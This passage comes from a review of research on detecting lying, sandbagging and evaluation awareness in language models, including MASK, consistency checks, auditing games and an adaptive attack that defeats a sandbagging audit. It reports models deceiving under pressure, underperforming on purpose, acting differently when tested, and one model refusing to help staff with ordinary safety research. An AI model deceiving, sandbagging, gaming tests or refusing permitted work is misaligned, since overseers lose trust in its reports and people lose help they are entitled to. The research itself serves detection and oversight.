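| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 35.8% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least often but also gave the fewest honest answers. On most items it either evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict.

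Two further checks suggest that MASK mostly measures what it is meant to. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues took it out of its role and asked whether its answer had been true. These self-reports matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK marked as honest or lies. In a sample of 150 items, the automatic results matched those based on human labels 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

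Role-play remains a difficulty. Ren and colleagues left obviously fictional scenes out of MASK, but many of its prompts still give the model a job or a persona. About half of the disinformation prompts ask directly for a false claim. A model that writes the claim is obeying its user, but MASK counts it as a lie because it could deceive other readers.

Scores have risen considerably since the first tests. The leaderboard uses 500 unpublished items and shows the percentage on which each model did not lie. In October 2026 the highest score was 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with reasoning turned on, and Claude Opus 4 scored 87.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without it. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to lie more. The high scores of some later models suggest that developers can counteract that tendency.

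A high score doesn't necessarily mean a model usually tells the truth, because evasions and missing beliefs also count in its favor. According to Scale Labs, these make up about 25% to 35% of responses. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, objects that a model could raise its score just by becoming more evasive or less consistent. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, its creators said they kept the items on which a model has no belief because dropping them would leave each model with a different set of items, which might make comparisons unfair.

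The comparison between old and new models may be biased too. The pressure prompts were developed on models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, by looking for prompts that made those models lie. Newer models didn't face prompts tailored to their own weaknesses, and they may also be better at recognizing that a scenario is a test.

### Stable answers as a sign of knowledge

Two studies from August 2026 used consistency to examine other properties of a model's answers. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested whether stable answers are more likely to be correct. Its method, cross-contextual consistency (C3), adds a sentence before the question that is on the same topic but doesn't hint at the answer. For example, a question about which record a singer released in 2019 might follow a remark that artists can release records in any year of their careers.

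The model answers the original question 30 times and the versions with added sentences another 30 times. The score is

$$C3 = 1 - D,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of answers, scaled from 0 to 1. If a model names the same record in both sets, the score is close to 1. If the added sentences make it name different records, the score falls.

Wu and colleagues compared C3 with two simpler methods: agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt and agreement across paraphrases. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models.

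| Test | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrase agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

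C3 did best on all six tests, although its lead over repeated sampling was only 0.015 to 0.079. Paraphrasing did worse than repeated sampling, and Wu and colleagues think this is partly because a paraphrase can change the question's meaning. The models' stated confidence was nearly useless, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54.

Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which models gave the same wrong answer in every context, as people with a shared misconception would. These answers get high consistency scores, so the score can't identify them as errors, which probably explains the weak result on statistics.

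The study includes correct answers and mistakes but no lies, so the AUROCs don't show how well C3 would detect dishonesty. A model that stuck to a lie might well score as high as one telling the truth. C3 could be more useful for the belief check in a test like MASK. MASK asks its main question three times in the same words, and the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that changing the surrounding text would reveal a little more about whether the model knows the answer.

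### Paraphrase consistency and hidden reasoning

The other study is about reasoning that a model doesn't show. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, gave two small Qwen models the same questions under three instructions. One asked for step-by-step reasoning, one for the answer alone, and a neutral one said nothing about reasoning. They then measured which of the two explicit conditions the neutral behavior resembled more:

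$$\text{score} = D(\text{neutral}, \text{answer only}) - D(\text{neutral}, \text{step by step}).$$

The distance $D$ combines six measurements, including how uncertain the model is about each next token and how often it gives the same answer to a paraphrased question. A positive score means the neutral behavior is closer to step-by-step reasoning.

On 50 grade-school math problems, the scores adjusted for answer length were +1.87 for the model trained to reason and +1.41 for the ordinary one. On simple sums and factual questions, which require little reasoning, seven of eight adjusted scores were not significantly above zero. Paraphrase consistency was one of the strongest contributors to the math result.

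Singh and colleagues say that the score doesn't prove that a model has reasoned in secret. A simpler explanation is that the score may partly reflect reasoning written out in the answers, even after the adjustment for length. The neutral instruction allowed the models to show their working, and their neutral answers were often long.

Singh and colleagues' audit of the paraphrases is more relevant to disagreement checks. A model wrote two paraphrases of each of 200 questions, and they examined all 400. In 13 paraphrases, the numbers differed from those in the original. They judged the quantities equivalent, as when "a decade" became "10 years", but some of the paraphrases made the problem easier. One replaced a statement that someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two with "the remaining 3", which gives the result of the subtraction. A model that failed the original problem might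 solve this version, and the paraphraser would have caused the disagreement.

Another six paraphrases, all of math problems, stopped mid-sentence, so 6% of the 100 math paraphrases might have lacked information needed for the answer. The audit compared only numbers, so it would have missed a paraphrase that kept the numbers but changed the relation between them.

The paraphraser also created agreement between answers. For 69% of the questions, it wrote the same paraphrase twice, so the second one added no information. For eight math problems, the paraphrases were identical to the original question, so the model necessarily gave the same answer. On the other math problems, rewording changed the answer about 15% to 21% of the time. A dishonesty detector would have to allow for that much disagreement on ordinary arithmetic.

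### Asking unrelated questions

If a model repeats its lie when asked again, asking about something else may be a better way to detect it. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some are about lying in general, some are simple factual questions, and others have no sensible answer, such as a request to choose randomly between yes and no.

The detector asks each question immediately after the suspicious statement, then resets the conversation before asking the next. A simple classifier turns the 48 answers into a probability that the statement was a lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained it on 1,792 true and false statements from GPT-3.5, which they had prompted either to be honest or to lie. The classifier therefore compares the model's answers with the patterns that usually follow truths and lies. The next table shows how well the same classifier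 worked in other settings.

| Setting | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New topics | above 0.99 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3, trained to lie | 0.94–1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, trained to lie | 0.46–1.00 |
| Role-play in which lying serves a goal | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised the last figure to 0.74. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" was useless because it never admitted to lying.

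The detector seems to respond to a model's readiness to keep lying. Its output correlated strongly with how often the model lied later in the conversation. It raised false alarms when a model had instructions to lie but hadn't yet done so, and it missed lies when a model had instructions to be truthful from then on. A model that told one useful lie and was otherwise honest might therefore escape detection.

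### Test models that may not be lying

Researchers often test lie detectors on models that they have trained to deceive. A detector's accuracy on these models means little unless the models believe the opposite of what they say. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, questions whether they do. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, but it may also have come to believe that it is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex.

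Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and concluded that the evidence of belief was not strong enough for any of them. For three of the families, the creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The best evidence came from models trained to assume that the user is male or female and to deny knowing it. But the version trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one in 23% of new situations.

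They then trained 13 models that mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. They also looked for signs of the belief in unfamiliar tasks. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the word for "pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. The models trained to assume a gender acted on that assumption in 60% to 78% of such tasks, depending on which Qwen model they were built from.

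The method based on unrelated questions did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.85 on models prompted to lie and 0.50 on the trained models. Part of the drop came from a threshold that didn't carry over to the trained models. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.93 to 0.62. A judge model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the belief.

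The study didn't test consistency checks, but the same uncertainty affects them. The model trained to say that the sky is green would probably give that answer to every paraphrase of the question, so a consistency check wouldn't flag it. The check has missed a lie if the model still believes that the sky is blue, but not if the training changed its belief. An evaluation that labels every such answer a lie would underrate the check when the belief has changed.

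A consistency check can also wrongly suggest dishonesty. Some test models perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Their answers with and without the password would differ greatly, which would help someone looking for hidden behavior. But the difference would not establish dishonesty, since the model may only have learned to respond to the password.

To show that a model is lying, researchers need a situation in which it reveals its real belief, and Cooney and colleagues point out that finding one is already a form of lie detection. A collection of verified lies will therefore leave out any lie that the model tells in every situation, so a consistency check will look better on that collection than it would in practice. MASK has the same limitation, because if a model also lied in response to the neutral questions, MASK would record the lie as its belief and count the same answer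 under pressure as honest.

The translation tasks suggest a better second view. These models had learned to deny knowing the user's gender, so paraphrasing the direct question would probably have produced another denial. Translating the sentence made the models choose between two gendered forms of a word, and their choice often revealed which gender they had assumed. But testers can design such a task only if they already suspect what the model is hiding.

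## Comparing behavior under test wording and everyday wording

Developers test a model before release to learn how it will behave with real users. The results will mislead them if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. *Evaluation awareness* refers to both the ability to recognize a test and any resulting change in behavior. Test prompts are often recognizable because they are longer and more formally structured than ordinary messages.

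To check whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be tested, researchers write the same request in two ways, one that looks like a test and one that looks like everyday use. Only the signs of a test should differ between them. If the model behaves very differently on the two versions, its test results may be a poor guide to its behavior in real use. MASK also compares answers to one question in two settings, but it adds pressure to lie.

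### Rewriting test prompts as everyday requests

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, started with 371 role-play prompts that give the model a character and usually a reason to lie. The prompts came from an earlier project whose researchers hadn't tried to make them realistic. The method has five steps:

1. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scores how closely a prompt resembles everyday use.
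2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes seven shorter, more conversational versions without labels or lists.
3. The version with the highest probe score becomes the rewrite. If none scores higher than the original, the original stays.
4. The researchers check all 371 results by hand to confirm that they keep the original intent.
5. Six models answer both versions, and judge models label each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

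The labels agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 answers. The table shows the share of each kind of answer before and after rewriting, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7% → 22.4% | 94.3% → 55.1% | 0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2% → 19.4% | 90.6% → 55.0% | 3.2% → 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% → 38.0% | 55.3% → 26.1% | 38.3% → 35.8% |
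| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 19.7% | 63.2% → 39.7% | 22.2% → 40.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.7% → 13.5% | 92.4% → 69.7% | 1.9% → 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.2% → 14.6% | 78.4% → 75.7% | 8.4% → 9.7% |

When the wording looked like everyday use, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, and honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave well on tests and worse in use. It also contradicts the conclusion Xiong and colleagues draw from these results, that test scores are optimistic upper bounds on real behavior.

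The rewriting also changed what the models had to do. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. When the manager asked what happened, Claude stayed in character and blamed technical problems. In the rewrite, a user who has missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude advised the user to take responsibility. Both versions contain the same facts and the same wish to avoid blame, so the rewrite could pass a check of intent even though it changed the task from playing a role to giving advice.

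The same change could explain many of the new refusals. Another prompt casts the model as an employee spreading false rumors about a colleague named Emily. In the rewrite, a user asks for help damaging Emily's reputation, which a model has good reason to refuse whether or not it detects a test.

### Whether the probe biased the rewrites

The probe was trained on Llama 3.3 70B's activations, so choosing the highest-scoring rewrite favors wording that this model in particular represents as everyday use. Llama had the largest drop in deceptive answers, at 39 points. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this possible advantage, but it can't explain the whole effect, because deceptive answers also fell by 36 points for Gemini and 29 for Claude.

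A more serious bias could affect every model. People often ask chat models for advice in the first person, so the probe may give high scores to prompts written that way. Selecting rewrites by score would then favor those that changed the task most. Xiong and colleagues found that larger increases in the score went with more shifts away from deception, at least in the larger models, but this would also happen if the changed task caused the shifts.

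The six rejected versions of each prompt could help show whether realism, as the probe measures it, caused the drop in deception. If low-scoring rewrites reduced deception just as much, the cause would be something else. For its control, which made random changes to sentences, the paper reports only that probe scores hardly changed and gives no results for the models' answers.

The rewriting also made the prompts only somewhat more realistic. The probe classified 26.4% of them as everyday use, up from 14.8%, so nearly three quarters still counted as test-like.

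### The safety validity gap

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, give the difference between two versions a name and a formula. Let $S$ be a measure of safety, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be two contexts that match in meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test. The *safety validity gap* is

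$$\text{SVG}(S, c_1, c_2) = |S_{c_1} - S_{c_2}|.$$

In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, received 2,587 tasks, each described once as real and once as hypothetical. It firmly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones, a gap of 5.8 percentage points.

The gap doesn't show which version was safer or what replaced the refusals. The model complied about equally often with both versions (11.2% and 11.4%), and most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Nayan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the direction of each change along with its size.

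They also tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. A judge model measured how often the models complied.

| Framing of the request | Average compliance | Gap from the plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 18.0% | none |
| Described as a real situation | 12.2% | 0.058 |
| Described as something a grader will assess | 13.2% | 0.048 |

Mentioning a grader and calling the situation real both lowered compliance, and the gap between them is only 0.010. If models were simply more careful during tests, the first should make them safer and the second less safe. Perhaps either sentence makes a request seem more serious.

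Individual models varied widely around these averages. The largest drop in compliance was 44.3 points, for one model under one of these framings, while calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points. The results also depended on the scoring method. Scoring with the judge model gave significant changes in 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing, but searching for typical refusal phrases gave only one. With the phrase search, the average gap for the "real situation" framing was 0.006 instead of 0.058.

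As a control, Nayan and colleagues ran 120 harmless prompts through the same process but kept the text identical across conditions. The average gap was 0.0014 and the largest was 0.0083, or one prompt in 120. Random variation in the test equipment is therefore too small to explain the larger gaps. But because the prompts were identical, this control can't measure how much behavior changes when a prompt gains a sentence unrelated to testing.

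### Recognizing a test without acting on it

A model can contain information about whether it is being tested without using that information in its answers. Nayan and colleagues asked models to judge whether questions came from a test or from real use, then reworded the questions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A probe trained on the model's activations for the original questions still separated test questions from real-use questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A simpler probe stayed near chance on the same model, so the apparent strength of the internal signal depends on the type of probe.

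Much of models' apparent ability to recognize tests may come from recognizing their format. Of 37 models, 24 could tell test conversations from real ones better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost chance level.

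Contrary to expectation, models that were better at spotting test conversations were less affected by the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79. This was the only significant correlation among 15 pairs of measures, all supposedly about evaluation awareness.

Researchers can also alter the internal signal directly and leave the prompt unchanged. Nayan and colleagues pushed the activations at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B toward the pattern associated with real use, and harmful requests succeeded less often. Pushing toward the test pattern made them succeed more often. Success rates changed by about 7.5 points, and random pushes of the same kind had no such effect. This method avoids the risk that rewriting a prompt changes the task, and the direction of the effect agrees with the results of Xiong and colleagues. But the experiment covered only one small model, and the pattern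 could still partly represent format.

### Comparing test scenarios with real usage

Most of these studies compare two artificial prompts, neither of which came from a real user. The UK AI Security Institute had records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used them as a real-world reference. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, compared three sets of records:

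| Task | Environment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work by the institute's staff | Real |
| The same kinds of work, rebuilt from summaries of the real records | Simulated |
| AI safety research with opportunities for sabotage | Simulated |

In the simulations, another model played the user and made up the results of the agent's tool calls. The researchers modeled the agent's instructions and tools on those of Claude Code.

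Comparing the simulated and real records of ordinary work tests whether the simulation looks real. When Souly and colleagues showed models one record of each kind and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all the models they asked found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the real records. The models often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject, which simulating the tools and users better wouldn't change.

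Souly and colleagues argue that it isn't always a flaw if a scenario makes the agent suspect a test. If a company gave its agent the same sensitive work, the agent might suspect a test there too, and the scenario would still represent its behavior. This argument holds only if the model will actually face such tasks, and few tasks in the real records were as sensitive.

The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models from 2025. It couldn't measure a gap in sabotage between test and real use, because it compared the scenarios with real records on how realistic they seemed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and Sonnet also refused twice outside them, when staff asked for help with their own research. In one case, it declined to format some of the scenario descriptions because it objected to research involving deception.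 Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they show that the refusals weren't purely a product of the simulation.

### Looking for hidden ability

Changing the wording might also reveal *sandbagging*, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. In *Playing Dumb*, a researcher wrote each biosecurity question in two versions, a formal one that resembled a test item and a casual one that resembled a user's question. When models were instructed to sandbag, their accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two versions. The comparison can therefore reveal sandbagging requested in a prompt, which is probably easier to detect than sandbagging learned in training.

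Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The password let the team confirm that those two models still had the ability. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had made them.

In the first phase, the investigators mainly changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. They ran each model on the same test questions with 16 additions to this prompt and looked for improvements. They ranked the additions by how suspicious an improvement would be.

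| Kind of addition | Number of prompts | Expected effect on a model that isn't sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to answer badly | 3 | Lower scores |
| A prayer and biblical psalms | 3 | Little or none |
| Encouragement or incentives to try hard | 5 | Possibly a small improvement |
| False claims that an administrator has lifted all limits | 2 | Possibly an improvement |
| The persona of a famous scientist or programmer | 3 | An improvement through more careful reasoning |

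A model told to think like Richard Feynman may reason more carefully, so a higher score would be weak evidence that it had been underperforming. A psalm contains no help with chemistry, so if adding one to the prompt raises a chemistry score, one explanation is that the model had learned to underperform under the usual test prompt and the unfamiliar text disrupted that habit. A higher score after an instruction to answer badly would be even more suspicious.

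The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{improvement} \mid \text{sandbagging})}{P(\text{improvement} \mid \text{not sandbagging})}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if a psalm improves the performance of 30% of sandbagging models and 3% of others, the likelihood ratio is 10, and an improvement is strong evidence of sandbagging. If it improves the performance of 30% of both groups, the ratio is 1, and an improvement is no evidence of sandbagging.

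The results were close to the second case. Apparently irrelevant prompts often improved models that weren't sandbagging, sometimes more than they improved the sandbagging ones. A trusted reference model didn't help the investigators decide which improvements were normal, because different models responded to different prompts. When Taylor and colleagues later compared all the results with the true labels, they found no significant difference in average improvement between tasks where a model was sandbagging and tasks where it wasn't.

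The next table shows how likely the investigators thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the first team had done | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to underperform on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Trained it to overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
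| Maple | Trained it to switch languages occasionally | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a small model to look like a large one | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the investigators classified only Oak correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which had learned to imitate the mistakes of a real, weaker model. They suspected all three harmless models. Maple's success rate at tic-tac-toe, for example, rose from 5% to 48% when the prompt included a winning game, but the opponent always played the same way, so Maple could win by copying the moves.

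In the second phase, the investigators could train the models. Training on one correct answer to a test question exposed Cedar, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks. Later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 points. The training restored the abilities of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. With only one team of investigators and five models, the game can't give a reliable error rate.

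### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

*Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) proposes comparing a model's answers to paraphrases of a question, without measuring whether the score improves. It argues that a model that lacks an ability should fail in a consistent way, whereas a model that fakes a weakness has to choose how to fail each time, and those choices may not match. The method, called C³, converts the answers into vectors and averages the distances between them. It is different from Wu and colleagues' C3.

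In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, comparing a model's behavior under test wording and everyday wording caught 67% of sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%. Probes trained to detect deception caught 89% when the test mixed different models but only 2% when the sandbagging and honest answers came from the same model. The probes had learned to recognize which model was answering, a problem that comparing a model with itself avoids.

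Cedar would be a harder case. It learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes may be about as consistent as that model's.

### Shuffling the answer options

The answer options in a multiple-choice test can be moved to different letters without changing the question. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) uses this transformation to show whether a model instructed to fail is avoiding correct answers or just favoring certain positions.

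The idea came from tests for faked memory loss, in which a patient who scores well below chance must know many of the answers to avoid them. A pilot, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), looked for the same pattern in small language models and didn't find it. Instead, Llama 3 8B shifted toward options E and F when prompted to underperform. That shift might reflect a tendency of the model or the order of the options in the test.

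Cacioli used 2,000 ten-option questions and moved all of a question's options by the same number of places, so that an option at C might move to G. The model's choices should move with the options if it chose wrong answers by their content, but the overall pattern of letters should stay the same if it chose by position.

Of three models, only Llama 3 8B clearly followed the instruction to underperform. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose E on 51.2% of the questions. After the options moved, it still chose E on 49.9%. Cacioli compared the distributions of chosen letters using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Moving the options produced a divergence of 0.027, compared with 0.386 for the instruction to underperform. As with STRIP, an output that changes too little is suspicious.

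With the options moved, the model's accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The content of the options also influenced its choices, since it chose E about half the time overall but 72.1% of the time when E was correct.

The results for individual questions were less clear. Before collecting data, Cacioli decided to conclude that the model tracked positions only if it chose the same letter after the move on more than 50% of questions. It did so on 37.3%, and its choice followed the content on 19.7%. The result was ambiguous by the study's main criterion, so the claim that the model prefers certain positions depends on the overall pattern.

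A tester could easily check for this pattern using only the model's answers. But Cacioli observed it in one small model that was explicitly told to underperform, and didn't measure how often other unusual prompts cause it. A more capable model could choose wrong answers based on their content and spread them evenly across the answer letters.

A developer may also train a model to get past a particular check. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that retraining a sandbagging model against a text-based audit cut the audit's AUROC from 0.978 to 0.560.

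### Separating the signs of a test from the task

If a model behaves differently under two wordings, its behavior depends on something that changed between them. To attribute the difference to evaluation awareness, researchers need to vary the signs of a test and the task separately. For the role-play prompts of Xiong and colleagues, they would write four versions of each scenario, one for each combination. The table gives invented rates of deceptive answers.

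| | Test wording | Everyday wording |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the employee | 60% | 55% |
| Advising the employee | 38% | 35% |

Comparing only the top left and bottom right cells gives a gap of 25 points, about the average drop that Xiong and colleagues found. In this example, the wording accounts for 3 to 5 points, and changing from acting to advising accounts for 20 to 22. The real proportions are unknown because the study didn't include the other two versions.

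A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. The model may recognize both versions as tests, which is plausible when a probe still classifies most rewritten prompts as test-like. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as some did across the 35 models in the HarmBench experiment. The behavior may also depend on something that is the same in both versions. Oak underperformed on hacking tasks when the list of available tools had its usual indentation and recovered when the indentation was narrower. A tester who rewrote the request in everyday language but left the tool list alone would have compared two low scores and found no gap.
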